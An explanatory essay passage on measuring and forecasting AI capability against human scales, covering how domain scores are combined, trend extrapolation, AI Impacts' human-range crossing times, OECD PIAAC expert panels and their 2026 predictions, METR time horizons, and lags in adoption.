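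Fourati argues that weaknesses should be penalised because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory in people. Hendrycks and colleagues agree in principle and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding ability scores into a total. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing with no long-term memory storage, so that weakness evidently didn't prevent it from doing well on short tasks. It would matter far more in a job that takes months to learn.

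In practice, a strength usually makes up for only part of a weakness. Developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, much as a forgetful person relies on notes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation and fails when work requires weeks of accumulated experience. The right rule for combining scores therefore depends on the task, which a single rule for general intelligence cannot take into account.

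The problem also occurs within domains. GPT-5 scored zero on at least one ability in seven of the ten domains. Its 70% score for reasoning includes full marks for deduction and none for adaptation. Fourati recalculated that score with a weighted geometric mean and got 19%, though this figure depends on the same arbitrary floor.

Other researchers combine the scores differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of a few broad domains, including one for sensory and motor ability. The coevolution paper reduces the ten domains to two dimensions and includes vision and hearing in neither.

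### The case for reporting only a profile

A profile is more informative than a total, because readers can calculate any total they like from it but can't work backwards. A system with 5.7 points in every domain would have the same AGI score as GPT-5, but it would be worse at mathematics and far better at remembering what its user said last week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

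The argument for omitting the total is that people will quote it alone. "57%" is easy to repeat and to mistake for a measure of how much work remains, even though the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first. A single number is easier to defend for people than for machines, because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others.

Even without a total score, deciding whether a system has reached human level requires a rule for turning the separate scores into a yes or a no. If Burnell and colleagues' standard for a yes is a score above the median on all ten faculties, the lowest percentile decides the result, which is the minimum rule applied to percentiles. Readers who form an overall impression from a chart of ten bars are also combining the scores, but nobody can check the rule they use, whereas a published formula at least lets others see what its author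 assumed.

For practical decisions, it makes more sense to set a minimum for each ability the work requires and ignore the rest. A company choosing software to transcribe calls doesn't need the software to plan, and a hospital choosing a system to monitor patients for weeks can't accept a zero for memory, however good the system is at calculus.

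## Forecasting with human scales, and how the forecasts turned out

To estimate when machines will reach a chosen level of ability, researchers can place the best machines on a human scale at several dates, then extend the trend or ask experts to predict the next point. The best test of this method so far is a pair of studies in which computer scientists judged how well AI could answer questions from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. Both studies included predictions for 2026.

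### Extending a trend

Suppose the best AI system scores at the 20th percentile of adults on a reasoning test one year, and the best system the next year scores at the 50th. The top machine score has risen from 0.84 standard deviations (SDs) below the adult mean to the mean itself. If it keeps rising by 0.84 SDs a year, it will reach the 90th percentile, 1.28 SDs above the mean, 1.5 years after the second test. It will reach the 99th percentile, 2.33 SDs above the mean, 2.8 years after that test.

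Extending the percentiles themselves would give a different answer. At 30 percentile points a year, machines would reach the 99th percentile in 1.6 years and pass the 100th soon afterwards, which is impossible.

The forecast assumes that machines will keep gaining the same number of SDs each year. But SDs measure how much people differ from one another, and there is no reason a year of engineering should move a machine by a fixed number of them. Whether progress seems to be slowing can also depend on the scale. In the ImageNet contest, the winning error rate fell by 11.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2012, but by only 9.7 over the next two years. As a share of the remaining errors, however, the reduction rose from 42% to 59%. The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim because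 gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

The test must also measure the same ability in both systems, up to the 99th percentile. If developers trained the second system on similar questions, some of the 0.84 comes from practice. Drift in the human norms matters much less, since 0.2 SD a decade amounts to only 0.06 SD in three years.

Measurement error can matter a lot when there are only two dates. If each score has a standard error of 0.2 SD, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28. The yearly gain could easily be as low as 0.56 SDs or as high as 1.12, which would make the wait for the 99th percentile 4.2 years or 2.1 years, respectively.

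### How long machines took to cross the human range

A machine that improved by 0.84 SDs a year would go from the 1st percentile to the 99th in five and a half years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, has estimated how long real machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people.

| | Beginner's level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
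| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings. A 1957 program played at about 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2851. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program has the higher rating. The 1957 starting date is less certain, because it comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no source.

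The evidence for early Go programs is also poor. They didn't play in tournaments, so nobody rated them, and the date they entered the human performance range rests on informed guesses from a programmer and a Go website. The date they passed the top of the range is firmer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and that a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

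For image recognition, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes Karpathy's 5.1% error as the trained human level. The untrained level comes from just five people, whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet
passed the median in 2012 but not the best of the five. If AI Impacts had used the best score as the untrained level, AI would have taken less than three years to cross the human range.

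Much of the apparent speedup in the table, with machines crossing the human range faster than they used to, comes from differences in how wide that range is. A chess player rated 800 could expect to score about one point in 130,000 games against Kasparov. Converted to the Elo scale, which measures odds, the gap between 81% and 95% accuracy on ImageNet is about 256 points, compared with 2,051 for the chess range. Chess programs gained about 42 points a year and image recognition about 85. By this rough measure, image recognition improved only twice as fast, although it crossed the human range 16 times as quickly. A forecaster therefore can't apply the crossing time for one ability to another without knowing how much people differ in each.

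There are also very few cases to learn from. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* adds only draughts and the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, so most of the examples are games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by the same question, found that developers sometimes test programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when the programs passed a beginner. More recent programs may cross the human range much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, the best AI scores rose from under 1% to probably above the typical tester's in six months.

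### Experts rate AI on PIAAC's literacy questions

In 2016 Elliott brought together 11 computer scientists for two days to judge whether AI could answer PIAAC's questions on literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. They rated each question yes, no or maybe. They could consider only existing techniques, but could assume that a team would spend up to a year and $1 million adapting them. In Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott compares this with what a large company might spend on automating reading tasks that its workers do often.

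The average of the experts' answers put computers' literacy at about that of Level 2 adults. To get an upper bound, Elliott also counted a question as solvable if at least three experts thought it was, which put computers close to Level 3. The experts thought computers could handle questions where a keyword search would find the answer, but not those requiring a full understanding of the text.

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with another panel of 11 experts, six of whom had served on the first. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023) describes the method and results. The experts rated their confidence that AI could answer each question, using the same scale that the OECD later used for occupational tasks, and then discussed their ratings for four hours. The OECD set aside the "maybe" and "don't know" answers and treated a question as solvable if most of the rest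 were yes. It then recalculated the 2016 results in the same way.

| Share of literacy questions solved | Level 1 and below | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, as rated in 2016 | 100% | 71% | 48% | 20% | 55% |
| AI, as rated in 2021 | 100% | 93% | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Average adult | 90% | 68% | 43% | 20% | 50% |

In 2016 the experts thought AI would do about as well as the average adult. By 2021 they placed AI between a typical Level 3 adult, who would get 67% of all the questions right, and a typical Level 4 adult, who would get 86%. The OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy.

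The change of panel alone can't explain the improvement, because the overall result rose even more among the six experts who took part both times, from 48% to 85%. The OECD attributes the improvement to language models that developers train on huge amounts of text and then adapt to particular tasks, an approach that took off in 2018.

The figures for the hardest questions are the least reliable. Only 12 questions were at Level 4 or above, and the 2021 panel reached a majority on ten of them, so changing the verdict on one question would have moved the result by ten percentage points. The comparison also shows only how expert opinion changed, since nobody built a system and gave it the test in either year.

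### Why AI seemed to get worse at numeracy

The same method gave an implausible result for numeracy. The experts' ratings implied that AI could solve about 80% of the questions in 2016 but only 66% in the later study.

| Share of numeracy questions solved | Level 1 and below | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, as rated in 2021–2022 | 67% | 75% | 63% | 40% |

The later panel was divided. Five experts thought AI could solve hardly any of the questions, and four thought it could solve almost all. At least two-thirds of those who gave a definite answer agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions. Majorities were so thin that one vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

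The experts disagreed mainly about what kind of system to imagine. One question showed a salesperson's travel log and asked how much the company owed her for her last trip. The answer requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. The optimists thought developers could train a system on similar tables. The pessimists doubted that one system could answer this question and all the others, which included maps, graphs and photographs. Vasile Rus, who took part in both studies, lowered his average rating from 70% to 2% because he was now imagining a much more general system.

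In September 2022 the OECD gave four specialists in mathematical reasoning clearer instructions and asked them to rate the questions. The 66% includes their answers. They also disagreed, but for a different reason. The rules still allowed a year to adapt existing techniques, and the field was moving so fast that three of them thought a year would probably be enough for AI to solve the test. The fourth also expected AI to be able to solve it within a year, but he rated the techniques as they were at the time.

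The six experts who took part in both studies showed no such decline. The share of Level 3 questions they considered solvable rose from 54% to 93%, and the share at Level 4 and above rose from 20% to 60%. Forecasters who compare ratings from different years therefore need the same raters, or at least raters who imagine the same kind of machine.

### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

Three of the experts in the 2016 study also predicted what AI would be able to do in 2026. In 2021, all 11 members of the new panel also made predictions for 2026, and the four specialists predicted the result for numeracy as a whole.

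| Prediction for 2026 | Made in 2016 | Made in 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 40% | 100% |

A prediction of 100% doesn't mean the experts were certain. If seven of the 11 had said yes to every question and four had said no, the majority rule would still have given 100%, although the average answer would have been 64%.

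No one appears to have published a test of a current model on PIAAC's questions. The nearest substitute is PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, solved 73% of the reading questions. The OECD's *Putting AI to the Test* finds that two versions of GPT did better than the average student in reading and science.

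ChatGPT was much weaker at mathematics. According to EDCentral, it first solved 28% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks, and a newer version solved 46% in March 2023. The OECD panel's prediction that AI would solve every numeracy question by 2026 could have seemed too optimistic then.

Later results suggest that the panel was right or nearly right. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) reports near-perfect scores for GPT-4o and o1 on a reading test for students. Also in 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so it should also be able to calculate travel expenses easily.

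Any remaining failures may be on questions that people find easy. One numeracy question requires counting packaged bottles in a photograph. It got the lowest rating in 2016 because the packaging partly hides the bottles and computers struggled to recognise them. In January 2026, the best model on BabyVision still scored only about half the adult score. A current model could therefore solve every hard question in PIAAC and still miscount the bottles, and we would need to test it directly to find out.

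The predictions from 2021 look better than those from 2016, especially for the hardest numeracy questions. They also covered five years instead of ten. The OECD chose the shorter period partly because researchers often have to predict their own progress over three to five years when they apply for grants.

The experts also did better than a simple trend would have. A straight line through the two literacy results, 55% and 80%, would reach 100% in 2025. A straight line in log-odds, which can never reach 100%, gives 93% for 2026. For numeracy, a straight line through 80% and 66% predicts a fall to 52%. The experts expected a rise because they knew that researchers had begun to build mathematical reasoning benchmarks and models that could handle both text and images. But this is only one successful forecast, about two abilities in which companies were investing heavily.

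### How the definition moves the date

Surveys about when AI will reach human level get very different answers, partly because they use different definitions of human level. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the views of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

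| Survey | What machines must do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| FRI, experts | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

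FRI's dates sound earlier than they are because its question assumed that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who holds both this view and the median view on the date thinks there is about a 40% chance by 2050, so their even-odds date is after 2050. FRI also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

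How much the choice of percentile affects the forecast date depends on how fast machines improve. The 90th percentile is 1.28 SDs above the median. A machine that gains 0.84 SDs a year covers that distance in about a year and a half, but one that gains 0.1 SD a year needs almost 13 years. Requiring machines to reach the chosen level in every occupation can matter even more than the percentile, because the date then depends on the occupation where they improve most slowly. FRI excludes jobs that are mainly physical, which removes many of the occupations most likely to be the slowest.

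The two AI Impacts dates are harder to explain. Both questions compare machines with human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers put the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. That gap must come from how people respond to the wording rather than from a higher human standard, so none of these medians can safely be treated as a measurement of how far away human-level AI is.

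### Working time as a ruler

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead of percentiles. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its *50% time horizon*.

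METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these values:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 320 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

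On this trend, going from 320 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, or about eight and a half months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much past data the forecaster includes.

The measure has no built-in human level, so the forecaster has to decide how long a task a model must complete for it to count as an important achievement. A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't show what share of programmers a model outperforms. Length is an imperfect measure of difficulty too, as Zhou and colleagues show with a question that contains ten simple additions. But employers pay for working time, so they can more easily see what a horizon of a day or a week would mean for them than what a standard score would.

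Although working time has no upper limit as a scale, METR can measure only the range its tasks cover. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because timing a month-long task means paying a skilled person for a month.

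### Beyond the human range

A human percentile stops being informative once a machine outperforms everyone. In July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, 656 points higher than Rybka's in 2006. Both programs outrated every human player, so a scale based on people would put both at the top, yet Rybka could expect to score only about 2% against the newer program.

Machines don't necessarily stop improving at the human maximum either. Chess programs gained about 47 rating points a year in the 14 years after they passed the best human player, slightly more than in the 49 years before. The comparison is rough because computer ratings come mostly from games between programs, but progress shows no sign of having slowed at the human level, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit. Forecasters can use a trend on a human scale to estimate when a machine will pass the best people,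 but not how much further it will go.

Machines can also raise the top of the human range. Magnus Carlsen, who has the highest rating of any human player, has called the chess program AlphaZero his hero. AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

### From research to use

A forecast of what computers will be able to do doesn't show when employers will use them to do it. In his 2017 study, Elliott estimated that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the PIAAC skills every day at a level that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them every day at a higher level, and the rest did not use them daily. But he thought the full effects would probably take several decades to appear, because new production technologies often take a decade or more to spread widely, and some never do. He had made a similar argument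 in 2014 about the 80% of jobs that machines might be able to do in principle.

The history of driverless cars supports his view. In 2005, a car from Stanford University finished a 212-kilometre desert race without a driver. Waymo, which grew out of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but people still do most of the world's driving.

Language models reached the public much faster. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT two and a half years later. Use by firms has grown more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, the share would reach 80% in about ten years, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*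 (August 2026) found that only 37% of the organisations it surveyed reported any effect on operating profit.

Elliott's argument has therefore held up fairly well for economy-wide changes, but less well for the time between a research result and a product that millions of people use. One likely reason is that adapting AI to a new task has become much cheaper. His experts imagined a team spending a year and up to $1 million to automate a set of reading tasks. An office worker can now give a general model such a task by typing an instruction. Robots still need hardware at every workplace, so his longer estimate is more plausible for physical work.

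In the decade after 2016, developers also produced far more capable techniques than the ones Elliott's experts had judged, and employers adopted those instead. A study of today's research can therefore underestimate what employers will be using in ten years, even if it is right about how slowly they adopt new tools.

The delay matters because Elliott saw it as time for schools and workers to prepare. He warned in 2018 that even a decade or two might not be enough, since education improves slowly. By 2025, nine years after his experts met, AI had gone in literacy from roughly the average adult's level to full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Over a similar period, adults' literacy scores fell in many more countries than they rose.
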